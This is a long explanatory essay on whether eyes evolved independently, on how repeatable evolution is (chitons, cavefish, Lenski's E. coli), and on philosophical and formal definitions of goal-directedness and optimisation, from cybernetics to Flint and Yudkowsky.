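A genetic discovery seemed to undermine the idea that eyes evolved more than once. Mammals need a gene called Pax6 to develop normal eyes, and fruit flies have a version of it called *eyeless*. In 1995 Walter Gehring's laboratory in Basel switched on *eyeless* in parts of fly larvae that normally become legs, wings and antennae, and eyes grew there. The mouse gene had the same effect, although it produced faceted fly eyes. Gehring argued that all animal eyes descend from a single prototype.

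The experiment shows that flies and mice inherited the gene and part of its role from a common ancestor. It does not show that the ancestor had a lens or a retina, because a gene that switches on the development of one structure can later switch on another. The roles of related genes differ even among cnidarians. Eye development involves Pax-B in a box jellyfish but Pax-A in *Cladonema*. *Deep Diversity*, a review of animal visual systems, notes that *eya*, another gene associated with eyes, is active in both the eyes and the gonads of *Cladonema*.

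Light-sensitive proteins called opsins give a sharper test of whether eyes evolved independently. Picciani and colleagues found that the opsins in the eyes of box jellyfish and *Cladonema* are only distantly related, and that each descends from opsins that worked outside eyes. If the two animals had inherited their eyes from a common ancestor, these opsins should be close relatives. Many eyeless cnidarians also use light to time activities such as spawning and feeding. Most likely, the common ancestor had scattered light-sensitive cells, and different descendants later evolved eyes that used different members of the old opsin family.

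The 2025 study, by Picciani and colleagues, compared the activity of thousands of genes in the eye-bearing organs of three distantly related jellyfish. For 2,682 genes that all three species share, the samples grouped by species rather than by organ. Even after a statistical correction for species differences, the eye-bearing organs differed more from one another than the mouths and stomachs did. Yet all three species used versions of genes that are also involved in vision in animals such as insects and vertebrates. The evidence is limited because the researchers analysed whole sense organs rather than eyes alone, and the box jellyfish data had no biological replicates.

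Biologists call this pattern deep homology, meaning that separately evolved structures use parts inherited from a common ancestor. Whether two eyes evolved independently therefore depends on which of their parts are compared. Nilsson (2009), in *The evolution of eyes and visually guided behaviour*, identifies four innovations that led to efficient eyes: effective light-absorbing pigments, dark pigment that shades the receptors from one side, folded membranes that hold more of the light-absorbing molecules, and focusing optics. Jellyfish lineages inherited opsins but added shading separately. Octopuses and humans evolved their lenses separately but may have inherited more than opsins, because the common ancestor of most animals with a front and a back probably already had simple cup-shaped eyes, according to *Remnants of ancestral larval eyes in an eyeless mollusk?*

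Kalluraya, Weitzel and colleagues argued in *Bacterial origin of a key innovation in the evolution of the vertebrate eye* (2023) that an ancestor of vertebrates acquired a bacterial gene more than 500 million years ago. The gene's modern descendant encodes a protein that carries light-sensitive molecules between the receptors and the tissue that regenerates them. Octopuses see well without this protein, so a gene acquired by chance can become essential to one lineage's eyes without being necessary for eyes in general.

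### Four new visual systems in chitons

Old origins are hard to reconstruct, so the most informative cases are recent ones in similar animals. Chitons are marine molluscs that cling to rocks under eight shell plates. The plates of nearly all chitons contain tiny sense organs, which respond to light but do not provide vision. Varney, Speiser and colleagues (2024), in *A morphological basis for path-dependent evolution of visual systems*, found that four lineages had separately evolved something better within the last 260 million years. They did so in two forms:

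| | Eyespots | Shell eyes |
|---|---|---|
| Number on one animal | Thousands | Hundreds |
| Width | 20 to 35 micrometres | Up to 145 micrometres |
| Image-forming lens | No | Yes, made of shell material |
| Slits in the front plate | 14 or more | 10 or fewer in most species |
| Separate origins | 2 | 2 |

Both forms provide spatial vision, since the scattered eyespots work together as a network. The form a lineage evolved was related to the number of slits through which nerves leave the shell plates. In the lineage that led to the genus *Chiton*, the number rose from about 8 or 9 to 12 or 13 before eyespots appeared. The extra slits had nothing to do with vision when they evolved. Varney and colleagues call such an event a critical junction, and they call the resulting pattern path dependence because an earlier change restricts what can evolve later.

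More slits did not make eyespots inevitable. Some close relatives of *Chiton* have 13 to 16 slits but no eyespots, apparently because they never evolved the denser array of sense organs that usually accompanies chiton vision. The evidence that slits came first is also weaker than four origins of vision would suggest. All known species in the other eyespot lineage have eyespots, so biologists have no eyeless close relatives to help them establish the order.

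The chitons also allow a rough check on the 1994 calculation. Eyespots in *Chiton* arose within a period of seven million years. Varney and colleagues compare this with the calculation's 364,000 generations, which they put at 2 million years at three years per generation, although the multiplication gives about 1.1 million. The agreement is loose either way, because seven million years is only the longest the change could have taken, and a chiton eyespot is much simpler than the lens eye that Nilsson and Pelger modelled.

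### When selection stops favouring sight

The blind cavefish mentioned earlier show why selection can act against sight. Moran, Softley and Warrant estimated in *The energetic cost of vision and the evolution of eyeless Mexican cavefish* (2015) that vision takes 15 per cent of resting metabolism in a one-gram fish and 5 per cent in an 8.5-gram fish. That energy is wasted in permanent darkness, so selection may favour fish with smaller eyes. Mutations that damage the eyes can also spread by drift because they no longer do any harm.

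Not all cavefish populations lost their sight through the same mutations. Borowsky reported in *Restoring sight in blind cavefish* (2008) that when he crossed blind fish from different caves, some of the young could see. The parents had damaged copies of different genes, so a hybrid could inherit at least one working copy of each gene it needed for sight. The loss of sight is therefore more repeatable than the mutations that cause it.

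Like cavefish, other lineages have lost their eyes. Tusk shells, molluscs that live buried in the seabed, have no eyes as adults, although their distant ancestors probably had them. Changing the simulated agents' task was enough to produce different eyes, and a change of habitat can have a larger effect.

### Replaying the tape

The eye is a standard example in the dispute about how repeatable evolution is. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding the tape of life, erasing what had happened and letting it run again. He predicted that any replay would lead "down a pathway radically different from the road actually taken" (quoted in *Contrasting effects of historical contingency on phenotypic and genomic trajectories*), and he called this contingency.

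Simon Conway Morris, also a palaeontologist, draws the opposite conclusion from convergence, the separate evolution of similar features. In *Evolution: like any other science it is predictable* (2010), he argues that evolution has "surprisingly few choices". Poisonous frogs in Madagascar evolved separately from the poison-arrow frogs of the American tropics but closely resemble them. Some Triassic reptiles were so like dinosaurs that palaeontologists mistook their remains for dinosaur remains. Flight evolved at least twice, and perhaps four times, among the two-legged dinosaurs related to birds. He acknowledges an obvious difficulty with this last example, which is that those dinosaurs already had feathers and walked on two legs, and that starting point may itself have been improbable. He answers with further examples of convergence, but the same difficulty applies to them because each also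 had its own starting point.

Neither side can rewind the history of animals, but Richard Lenski's laboratory can do something close to it with bacteria. In 1988 Lenski, who later worked on the Avida experiment, started 12 populations of *E. coli* from the same ancestral strain. His group moves each population to fresh medium every day and regularly freezes samples that it can revive later. All 12 populations became fitter than their ancestor, and *Microbial Experimental Evolution* reports that all 12 were still adapting after 61,500 generations.

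The ability to consume citrate evolved far less repeatably. The medium contains citrate as well as a little glucose, but *E. coli* normally cannot consume citrate when oxygen is present. One population evolved this ability after more than 30,000 generations, or about 15 years. Citrate users and non-users then lived side by side for over 10,000 generations before the non-users died out (Turner, Blount and Lenski, 2015, *Replaying Evolution to Test the Cause of Extinction of One Ecotype*). No other population acquired the ability in the following 20 years (Minnich and Hovde, 2025, *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*).

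The innovation might have required a single, extremely rare mutation that could have happened in any population at any time, or a more ordinary mutation that worked only in cells with certain earlier mutations. Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008) used the frozen samples to test these explanations. They found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the ancestor, or among 9 trillion cells from samples of the first 15,000 generations. Samples from later generations did produce citrate users again, though still rarely. This difference supports the second explanation.

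*Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* distinguishes two meanings of "contingent". A contingent event can be simply unlikely, or it can depend on an earlier event and be quite likely once that event has happened. Citrate use in Lenski's flask was contingent in both senses, since it depended on the population's history and was rare even given that history. The slits in chiton shells are evidence only of dependence on an earlier event.

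Conway Morris accepts the finding but calls the contingency "genuine, but of only parochial relevance". Most other microbes can use citrate, and wild *E. coli* sometimes gain the ability by picking up small rings of DNA called plasmids. A 2016 experiment by Minnich, Hovde and their colleagues also gives reason to doubt that the innovation is intrinsically difficult. They selected *E. coli* directly for growth on citrate and obtained bacteria that could use it in as few as 12 to 100 generations.

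These replies change what is being predicted. Blount and colleagues asked whether a particular population, in a particular medium, would evolve the ability to use citrate. Conway Morris asks whether some microbe somewhere will have that ability, which allows vastly more chances and more routes, including the transfer of existing genes. Minnich and Hovde changed the environment to strengthen selection for citrate use. All of them can be right. Similarly, evolution may repeatedly produce some kind of eye even if no replay would produce a vertebrate.

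### One history, with connected trials

Even 12 well-controlled populations leave much uncertainty. If each had the same chance of evolving citrate use in the time available, one success in 12 gives a 95 per cent confidence interval for that chance of 0.2 to 38 per cent. For gains in fitness, which occurred in all 12, the interval starts at 74 per cent. The time limit matters too, because an observer who stopped the experiment after 14 years would have recorded no citrate users.

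Biologists cannot make the same calculation for eyes because they can count successes but have no agreed count of attempts. Corals and sea anemones belong to a branch with about 7,500 species, none known to have eyes, although some respond to light. It is unclear whether that branch counts as one failure or thousands, or whether it counts at all, since an animal fixed to a rock may have little use for an eye. Varney and colleagues add that most examples of convergence make poor replicates, because the lineages differ in body plan and way of life and so face different selection.

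The trials are also connected by common ancestry. Let T stand for the evolution of a light-sensing toolkit of opsins and associated proteins, and E for the later evolution of eyes in at least one lineage that has it. Then the chance that a living world evolves eyes by this route is

P(T and E) = P(T) × P(E | T).

Every origin in the jellyfish and chiton counts occurred in animals that already had the toolkit, so the counts provide evidence about the second factor but almost none about the first. We could observe the same forty origins of eyes whether opsins were nearly certain to evolve on any planet with life or extraordinarily unlikely.

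*Artificial Cambrian Intelligence*, the project page for the simulated agents, gives "Evolution happened once" as a reason for rerunning evolution in software. Unlike Earth's lineages, the simulated runs start separately, but they also begin with a photoreceptor, so they too estimate only the second factor.

A claim that evolution reliably produces eyes must therefore specify a starting point, an environment, a target and a length of time. Given animals with light-sensitive cells, a well-lit habitat in which the direction of light matters, and tens of millions of years, evolution has often produced a shaded patch of receptors. It has produced a lens eye less often, and nobody can yet estimate the probability of either. Biologists would need to find life that originated separately from ours to learn how likely the light-sensing toolkit was to evolve.

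## Can direction be defined by where a system ends up when disturbed?

Counting how often eyes have evolved independently is one way to test whether evolution tends towards particular results. A smaller system can be tested more directly by disturbing it, or starting it from somewhere else, and seeing whether it still ends up in the same place. Several definitions of goal-directedness use only this test. They do not mention plans or wishes, so a process without foresight could satisfy them.

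### Feedback and correction

An early definition of this kind appears in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), a founding paper of cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines. The paper calls behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to some final condition. A torpedo that homes in on a ship is purposeful in this sense, but a clock is not, because its movement has no final condition, even though someone made it for a purpose.

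"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) admits that the phrase "may be interpreted" in its definition of purposeful behaviour is vague, and it reserves the word "teleological" for behaviour controlled by negative feedback. In such behaviour, the gap between the present state and the goal determines what happens next, so an error in one direction leads to a correction in the other. Feedback can be predictive, as when a cat runs towards where a mouse will be, or non-predictive, as when an amoeba follows the source of its stimulus. The paper's non-predictive category therefore covers purposeful behaviour without foresight.

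Natural selection can work like the amoeba. Suppose that birds on an island survive best with wings of a certain length, and that survival falls off smoothly on either side. In a standard model of this situation, each generation closes a fixed fraction k of the gap between the average wing and the best one:

gap after t generations = (1 − k)ᵗ × starting gap.

If k is 1 per cent, the gap halves about every 69 generations, whether the wings start too long or too short. The gap shrinks because birds with wings closer to the best length leave more offspring, though no bird compares its wings with an ideal. This continues only while wing length still varies and the variation is heritable.

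Later writers wanted a definition that did not depend on a particular mechanism. The most influential were R. B. Braithwaite, Gerd Sommerhoff and the philosopher Ernest Nagel. Nagel's version, which Okasha (2022) reviews in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, has two main parts. A system shows plasticity if it can reach the goal by different routes and from different starting points. It shows persistence if it adjusts to stay on course despite disturbances. Nagel's example is the blood of mammals, which stays about 90 per cent water. When the blood has too much water the kidneys remove more of it, and when it has too little the muscles release some. Kodaj, in *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology*, uses Braithwaite's version of plasticity to define a much stronger kind of goal-directedness, which most physicalists would say does not exist.

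Disturbing a system can also separate outcomes that normally go together. Some freshwater plankton move up and down in the water each day. The philosopher Larry Wright argued that their goal is to keep the light around them constant, which experimenters can check with artificial lamps. Okasha thinks the benefit of this behaviour is probably something correlated with light, such as avoiding predators. The test can therefore show that the plankton track light, but they may do so because of some other benefit.

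### The marble in the bowl

A marble in a bowl shows plasticity, because it reaches the bottom from any point on the side, and persistence, because it returns there after a push. Nagel did not want to call the marble goal-directed, because then nearly every process would qualify and the concept would be superfluous. Following Sommerhoff, he added the requirement that the variables governing the system be independent, meaning the value of one at a given moment is compatible with any value of the others.

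Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, tries five ways of making this condition precise and finds that none of them works:

- *At least two independent variables govern the system.* A pendulum on a rubber band satisfies this, since temperature changes the length of the band independently of gravity.
- *At least two independent forces restore the system.* A pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet beneath it satisfies this.
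- *The restoring forces are also coordinated.* This excludes the regulation of water in the blood, because the kidneys and muscles each respond to the blood and not to each other.
- *The disturbing forces are independent of the restoring forces.* This excludes most genuine cases, since a goal-directed system matches its corrections to the disturbances.
- *They are independent except for the balance that the system itself produces.* This lets the marble back in, because the balance depends on the shape of the bowl and disappears if someone smashes it.

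Bedau concludes that no purely descriptive condition is enough, and that the definition must also refer to value. He also points out that a faulty system would count as directed towards its faulty result. For example, a thermostat stuck at 30 degrees returns a room to 30 degrees as reliably as a working one returns it to 20. This is a serious problem for a definition meant to cover thermostats and kidneys, which can malfunction. It matters less for evolution, because a lineage on a low fitness peak has not departed from a correct setting.

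In *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, Patrick Suppes quotes Nagel's remark that people before Newton regarded falling bodies and rising smoke as goal-directed. Nagel thought it an open question whether the modern distinction between goal-directed and other processes always has an objective basis.

### Guidance from outside

The philosopher Gunnar Babcock and the biologist Daniel McShea keep persistence and plasticity but add a claim about what produces them. In *An externalist teleology* (2021), they reject Aristotle's view that an inner nature moves living things towards their ends. They propose that a larger physical structure surrounds a goal-directed thing and guides it, an account they call field theory. *Agency as Internal Control* (2024) gives the example of a beetle guided by polarised light, and adds that this kind of goal-directedness requires no intention.

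A sea turtle uses the Earth's magnetic field to return to the beach where it hatched. If a current carries it off course, it can still detect the field and correct its heading. It needs a brain to do this, but the information about its location comes from outside. This explains how behaviour can seem to depend on a future goal when it is guided by a field that exists now.

McShea (2023), in *Evolutionary trends and goal directedness*, extends the theory to lineages, with ecology as the field. The field must be physical, extend beyond the thing it guides, and stay stable long enough to guide it. His main example is the white-throated rail, a bird from Madagascar. It colonised the island of Aldabra more than 130,000 years ago and lost the ability to fly, probably because the island had no predators. The sea later covered the island and the flightless birds died out. When the island re-emerged,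 the same species recolonised it and became flightless a second time.

McShea calls this repetition a kind of plasticity. He adds that random variation must often have threatened to take the birds off course, and that the lineage kept returning. The evidence for both claims is thin. Plasticity means reaching the same result from different starting points, but both colonisations were by the same species, so they show only that the result is repeatable from much the same starting point. McShea infers the corrections along the way, which nobody observed. Convergence between more distant lineages, such as the chitons that evolved vision separately, is better evidence of plasticity.

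McShea accepts that field theory restates natural selection. He wants to show that selection has the same structure as other goal-directed systems, but the resulting category also includes changes that selection does not drive. In SARS-CoV-2, copying errors insert the RNA letter U more often than chance would predict. The share of U should therefore rise until further errors are harmful enough for selection to balance them. McShea counts this trend as goal-directed because the physics and chemistry of the molecules guide it. He excludes trends that happen by chance or follow from mathematics alone, such as a rise in the number of limbs from a minimum of zero. On this theory a lineage can be goal-directed without becoming better adapted, so "goal-directed" does not mean "optimising".

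### Flint's definition

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines optimisation itself in a similar way. An optimising system tends to move towards a set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, and keeps doing so despite disturbances. A configuration is an arrangement of everything in the system, including the parts that move it towards the target. A building site's configuration, for instance, includes the builders. If someone removed a wall during the night, the builders would replace it the next day.

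His first example is a program that computes the square root of two. It starts with an estimate x and repeatedly reduces the score (x² − 2)², which is zero when x is the right answer. Each step replaces x with

x − 0.001 × 4x(x² − 2).

From x = 1 the next estimate is 1.004, and later ones approach 1.414. If someone overwrites the estimate while the program is running, the program continues from the new number and still reaches the answer. Most programs would crash or give a wrong result after such interference.

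Flint's code does not find the positive root from every initial estimate, although he says the estimate can be "any number whatsoever". It converges to the positive root from every starting point between 0 and about 15.9. From −1 it converges to the negative root, at 0 it stops immediately, and from 100 each estimate is further from the answer than the last. The program still satisfies the definition, but the edges of its basin depend on details such as the step size, and finding them takes some calculation.

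Flint compares optimising systems along three dimensions:

- *Robustness* is the number of ways in which one can disturb the system, and how severely, without changing where it tends to go.
- *Duality* is the extent to which one part does the optimising and another part undergoes it. A robot moving a vase has high duality, and a growing tree has none.
- *Retargetability* is how easily a tiny change can give the system a different target. Changing a few memory cells could make the robot take the vase elsewhere, but no such change would make a ball roll to a different part of a valley.

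His verdicts on particular systems show how the definition works:

| System | Target | Effect of a disturbance | Optimising system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a valley | Ball at the bottom | It rolls to the bottom from its new position | Yes, weakly |
| The same, with a robot programmed to get the ball down | Ball at the bottom | The robot also lifts the ball over barriers | Yes, more strongly |
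| Moving billiard balls | None | The balls come to rest somewhere else | No |
| Satellite | None | It stays in its new orbit | No |
| Tree | Tree at its full size | It grows new branches, or even a new trunk | Yes |
| Water in a capped bottle | Same as the basin | A molecule placed outside stays outside | No |

Whether a satellite has a target, and what that target is, depends on how the system is described. Flint later gives a satellite in orbit as an example of a limit cycle, a loop to which a system returns, but his first verdict was right because nothing draws a disturbed satellite back to its old orbit. A satellite with thrusters, however, can correct its course, so its orbit is a target. A low satellite without thrusters will eventually fall to Earth because of atmospheric drag, which makes the ground its target.

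Daniel Filan proposed the bottle cap as a counterexample to some definitions of optimisation. A cap keeps water molecules in a small region when they could have been anywhere, but nobody would call it an optimiser. Flint answers that the molecules start in the bottle and stay there, so the target is no smaller than the basin. If the basin were enlarged to include molecules elsewhere in the room, an ordinary cap would not bring them in. A cap that let molecules in but not out would pass the test, although it would need a supply of energy to keep doing so.

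Filan's other case is a person's liver. The person could not earn money without it, so Filan asks whether the liver optimises for a high bank balance. Flint replies that the person and the economy together form an optimising system, and that it is a mistake to look for the one part that does the optimising. He compares this to asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. The reply works because his definition applies only to whole systems, but for the same reason the definition cannot be used to distinguish the liver's contribution from the brain's.

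### An evolving population

Flint mentions natural selection only when discussing the tree. He says it may explain how the tree came to exist but does not drive the tree's growth. Applying his definition to evolution requires choosing a larger system and specifying its target.

One attempt, in the comments on his essay, treats the whole planet as the system. The configurations are all arrangements of matter on it, the basin is the set of arrangements that include life, and the target is any arrangement in which the kinds and numbers of living things stay roughly stable. If a predator became so effective that it ate all its prey, it would die out too, and the remaining species would settle into a new balance. Many balances are possible, so the proposal does not imply that evolution aims at intelligence or any other particular trait.

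This target leaves out adaptation. A planet on which animals were still evolving better eyes would not meet it, even though a planet with a single kind of microbe in constant numbers would meet it perfectly. Species could also reach a balance without any of them changing, because the unstable combinations had died out. The target also needs to specify a period of time, since "roughly stable" means little without one.

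Locally well-adapted populations are a better candidate for the target. A population is locally well adapted if no single mutation could produce a variant that would leave more descendants than the prevailing type. The configurations are the possible mixtures of genotypes in a given environment, and the basin contains the viable populations that have, or can generate, the necessary variation. As with the tree, the target has many members, because there may be many local peaks.

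The asexual population described earlier, in which type A leaves 1.02 offspring for every 1.00 that type B leaves, is a simple test case. Suppose the target is at least 99 per cent A. If an experimenter removes A individuals until they make up only one in a thousand of the population, selection alone will restore them to 99 per cent in about 580 generations, so the system shows persistence, at least on average and in a large population.

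Mutation, by contrast, disturbs the population in every generation. If one A offspring in 10,000 mutates into B, the share of A levels off at about 99.5 per cent, which is inside the target. If more than about 2 per cent do, mutation removes A faster than selection can spread it, and A disappears, even though the population can recover from a single large disturbance.

Chance may also eliminate A from a small population. Suppose the population has 10,000 members and A arises again once in every hundred million births. A new copy then appears every 10,000 generations on average and has about a 4 per cent chance of spreading, so the average wait for a copy that spreads is 250,000 generations. Whether the population is still in the basin depends on how long the observer is prepared to wait. Flint suggests a time limit because every closed system eventually runs out of usable energy, but such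 a limit also works here.

Lenski's bacteria only partly fit this description, because all 12 populations were still adapting after more than 60,000 generations. They may be slowly approaching a peak, or they may be on a climb that never ends. If the climb never ends, the populations move along an ordering but have no target set to reach. Flint's money-maker raises the same difficulty, since a bank balance has no upper limit. He notices this but does not change the definition.

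On his three dimensions, a natural population is more like the tree than the robot. It can be robust, although extinction removes it from the basin permanently. Its duality is low because the organisms that selection changes also do the reproducing and form part of one another's environment. Duality is higher on a pigeon farm, where the breeder is separate from the birds. A breeder is also easy to retarget, since they only have to decide they want a different kind of tail. In the Avida experiment, editing the table of rewards would have changed the target. In the wild, changing the target usually means changing the environment, but the change can be small. For example, a few rats reaching a predator-free island could make flight useful to birds again.

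### Smaller by what measure?

The target has to be small compared with the basin, but Flint does not say how to compare them, and different ways of counting give very different answers for the same population with the same behaviour. Suppose the target is that at least 99 per cent of 10,000 organisms are A. It contains about one in a hundred of the possible numbers of A individuals, but fewer than one in 10²⁷⁶⁸ of the ways of assigning a type to each individual.

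Flint argues that the universe as a whole, although it tends towards maximum disorder, is not an optimising system, or is at most an extremely weak one, because nearly all possible configurations are already close to maximum disorder. This argument depends on a measure, some way of counting configurations.

Closed systems pose a further problem, because by Liouville's theorem the volume of the set of states that an isolated classical system might occupy never shrinks. A ball comes to rest at the bottom of a valley because friction passes its energy to the molecules of the air and ground. Differences in where the ball started become differences in how those molecules move. The set of possible outcomes shrinks only in a description that includes the ball's position and leaves out the molecules.

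*Defining optimization*, a page on the search for a formal definition, notes that optimisation could only be temporary in an ergodic system, because the system's trajectories eventually spread out through all the available states. The definition is still worth keeping, since biologists have good grounds for describing populations by traits or gene frequencies. But a claim that a population has moved into a small target is incomplete without a stated description and measure.

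### When the target moves

Flint requires the system to keep moving towards the same target set after a disturbance. But environments change, and the best wing length this century may not be the best in the next. Rosenblueth and colleagues allowed for moving goals, and thought continuous feedback was especially useful for reaching them. A homing torpedo's target, for example, is contact with the ship, wherever the ship is.

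The same solution can be applied to evolution if the configuration includes the environment. The target is then every combination of population and environment in which the population is well adapted. A change of climate counts as a disturbance that takes the system out of the target, and selection may bring it back. If the best wing length in the earlier model shifts by 0.01 millimetres per generation, and each generation closes 1 per cent of the gap, the average wing length settles about 1 millimetre behind the best. The population follows its target without reaching it, much as the amoeba follows a moving source.

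This works only if the environment changes slowly enough, which is why McShea requires fields to be stable. If the 2 per cent advantage switched between A and B every 100 generations, the ratio of A to B would rise about sevenfold and then fall back, and neither type would take over. If the environment responds to the population, as predators and parasites do, the population may keep cycling. If the target is defined as wherever the population goes, every process counts as directed.

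### Should a rolling ball count?

In a review published with Flint's essay, the reviewer objects that the definition is not new, because it describes what mathematicians call an attractor. The reviewer adds that the clause about disturbances is redundant, because a system that is still inside the basin after a disturbance will reach the target anyway. This is correct for a single disturbance to a system whose description is complete, but not for disturbances that keep coming, as the effect of a high mutation rate shows.

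The reviewer's more important complaint is that the definition includes too much. It would count bacteria as optimising for infection and runaway global warming as optimising for higher temperatures. The reviewer thinks an agent also has to learn, so that it can steer towards an outcome without knowing in advance what kind of world it is in.

Flint, McShea and *Defining optimization* all include simple attractors in their definitions. For Flint, a ball in a valley is a weak optimiser because it withstands only a narrow range of disturbances, and adding the robot makes the system a stronger one. McShea sees the ball as the simplest case of a property that comes in degrees. *Defining optimization* calls attractors "boring" and says that the more interesting optimisers are agents.

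Counting the ball as an optimising system is better than adding another condition to exclude it, given how badly Nagel's attempts turned out. It also makes the definition easier to apply, because nobody has to decide in advance which systems qualify. But it makes the conclusion that evolution is an optimising system much weaker, since the ball is one too. The difference between them would lie in how many kinds of disturbance a population can withstand and how many traits selection can adjust at once. McShea observes that gravity directs a ball in only three dimensions, while an ecology can act on every trait that affects how organisms interact with it.

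One can also accept all the evidence of persistence and plasticity and still deny that it shows a process is goal-directed. Mayr held that a process is goal-directed only if a programme guides it. Nagel objected that observers judge whether a process is goal-directed by watching what it does, without seeing any programme. Okasha answers that this confuses how we recognise goal-directedness with what it consists in. A biologist who sides with Mayr can therefore agree that rails on predator-free islands would lose the ability to fly every time, and still say that the lineage has no goal.

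## How can a process have a goal that nothing in it represents?

Dropping Mayr's demand for a programme creates the opposite problem, because everything then seems to have a goal. This is the trivial-target objection. For any outcome, one can define a function that scores 1 for that outcome and 0 for every other, and whatever produced the outcome has maximised that function. For example, a rock in a field maximises the function that scores 1 if the rock lies exactly where it does.

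Requiring steady progress doesn't exclude processes such as a rock weathering away. If a process never repeats a state, we can give its first state a score of 1, its second a score of 2, and so on, so that the score improves at every step. The minimal definition of an optimisation process therefore includes the rock. Flint's definition excludes the rock, because it does not roll back when someone moves it, but still includes a ball in a valley.

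Any of at least four requirements could exclude objectives chosen after the fact: that the system contains its objective, that an observer can identify the objective from the mechanism, that naming the objective shortens the description of what happens, or that the result exists because of its own effects.

### An objective inside the system

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) examines when a trained neural network is itself an optimiser. It defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or similar options for ones that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". Whether a system qualifies depends on the algorithm it runs, whatever its behaviour achieves. A bottle cap holds water in, but it is not an optimiser because it runs no search.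 The optimiser was the person who searched through possible designs for one that would hold water.

Hubinger and colleagues allow that even a brick arguably has an objective that its behaviour appears to optimise. But they add that this objective may be only a trivial function that scores 1 for whatever the brick does, and knowing that the brick optimises it is not useful.

Yet they also treat evolution as an optimiser. They write that, to a first approximation, it selects organisms for inclusive genetic fitness, which includes an organism's own reproduction and its effect on its relatives' reproduction. In a footnote, they add that the real situation is more complicated and that the comparison is only "an evocative analogy".

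*There are meaningful distinctions between evolution and other processes*, a draft essay posted online for comment, argues that evolution does not meet this definition. A person who designs a bottle cap is separate from the cap, but evolution is not a separate entity that acts on organisms. One could reply that the system optimises itself, but that system would be something like all the matter on the Earth's surface. The author considered this a weak argument and put more weight on the missing objective. A programmer who trains a model can write its objective into the computer, but no definition of fitness is written anywhere in nature. The essay's other main argument, from populations that evolve in circles, is about whether selection maximises anything.

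A critic in the comments answered that these differences are real but irrelevant. Some optimisation processes have a system that runs them and others don't, and a process unfolds in the same way whether or not anyone has written down its objective. The critic gave a line of computer code as an example:

y *= 1.5 - x * y * y / 2

This multiplies the current estimate, y, by 1.5 − xy²/2 and stores the result as the new y. Repeating it brings y closer and closer to 1/√x. Suppose that x is 4, so that the right answer is 0.5, and that the first estimate is 0.3:

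1. The multiplier is 1.5 − 0.18 = 1.32, which gives a new estimate of 0.396.
2. The next multiplier is about 1.19, which gives 0.470.
3. The next two estimates are 0.497 and 0.49998.

The multiplier is greater than 1 when the estimate is too low and less than 1 when it is too high. It equals 1 only at the right answer, where xy² = 1. The line comes from applying Newton's method, a standard way of solving equations, to 1/y² − x = 0. The critic describes the line as minimising the error |x − 1/y²|, but the program never calculates that error. A mathematician used the equation to derive the step, but the program would work the same way wherever the step came from.

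The line determines where the estimates end up, but not which score they improve on the way. It is also exactly one uphill step on the function y²/4 − xy⁴/8, which peaks at the same place. If x is 4 and the estimate is 0.8, the next estimate is 0.176. This step increases the critic's error from about 2.4 to 28, but it raises the second function from −0.045 to 0.007.

The author had guessed that a program without a written objective would be very inefficient, which is clearly false of this one. But an earlier example, AlphaZero, had already done more to change the author's mind. AlphaZero learns board games by playing against itself. Its opponent changes as it improves, so the best way to play changes too, much as the best body for an animal changes when its competitors evolve. Its training is still plainly optimisation. The author lost "substantial confidence" in the argument and no longer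 thought evolution was meaningfully distinct from other optimisers. One difference remained. A programmer can find the rule for checkmate inside the program and edit it, while the environment contains no such statement of fitness. The author concluded that the requirement of explicit representation needed changing.

That conclusion seems right, because the square-root program converges on its answer without a stored objective. The definition also excludes a thermostat, which stores a temperature but does not search through alternatives. A stored objective can still make a process easier to retarget, and it rules out a trivial target because the objective existed before the outcome did.

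### Reading the objective off the mechanism

The critic later guessed that Hubinger and colleagues required a represented objective in order to exclude rocks, and suggested a looser requirement that would also exclude them. Under this requirement, the objective should be fairly easy to deduce by inspecting how the process works, without simulating all of it. A function that scores 1 for the exact model that training produces fails this test, because nobody can write it down until training is over. The square-root program passes, because a little algebra shows where the multiplier equals 1.

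Natural selection also passes if the objective is fitness. If we know that type A is fitter than type B, we can predict without tracing each generation that A will probably replace B once A is common enough that chance is unlikely to eliminate it. But to deduce that eyes will evolve, we would also need to know how light travels, what the animal's tissues can do and how the animal lives. With enough of this information, a biologist might deduce a more specific objective, such as the ability to digest milk in Seger's example of herding peoples.

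This test is too generous in some cases and too strict in others. A coin with heads on both sides passes, because inspecting it shows that it will always land heads. So does a ball rolling into a valley, because the valley's shape shows where the ball will come to rest. But people have goals, even though nobody can easily read them off the wiring of their brains. The test excludes objectives that someone invents after the event, which answers the trivial-target objection, but it doesn't separate optimisation from simpler regularities.

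### When naming a goal shortens the description

Suppose that someone flips a coin 30 times and gets a random-looking string of heads and tails. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, an essay mainly about how to express optimisation in bits, asks how we know that no mind wanted exactly that string. His answer is that a claim about what a mind wants, and how powerful it is, should make the total description of events shorter. If L is the length of the shortest message in bits, the condition is

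L(goal) + L(events given the goal) < L(events).

A random string of 30 coin flips takes about 30 bits to report. Saying that a mind wanted this string saves no bits, because specifying the string that it wanted also takes about 30. The same is true of every trivial target, since its description already contains the outcome.

A coin that always lands heads is different, since "always heads" replaces a thousand bits with a few. Yudkowsky therefore adds that there should be no better description that leaves out optimisation. "The coin always lands heads" is as short as "the coin wants to land heads" and predicts just as much. He says a goal is worth mentioning when we can disturb a system and still predict a narrow final outcome, even though we cannot predict the intermediate steps in detail.

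Whether a thermostat passes this test depends on who applies it. A tenant who opens a window or lights the stove can predict the later temperature from the thermostat's setting alone. An engineer who knows the wiring can instead say that the heating comes on below 20 degrees, which is just as short and mentions no goal. Yudkowsky accepts that his criterion depends on the observer's knowledge, and writes that a powerful enough mind might not need to attribute goals even to a human.

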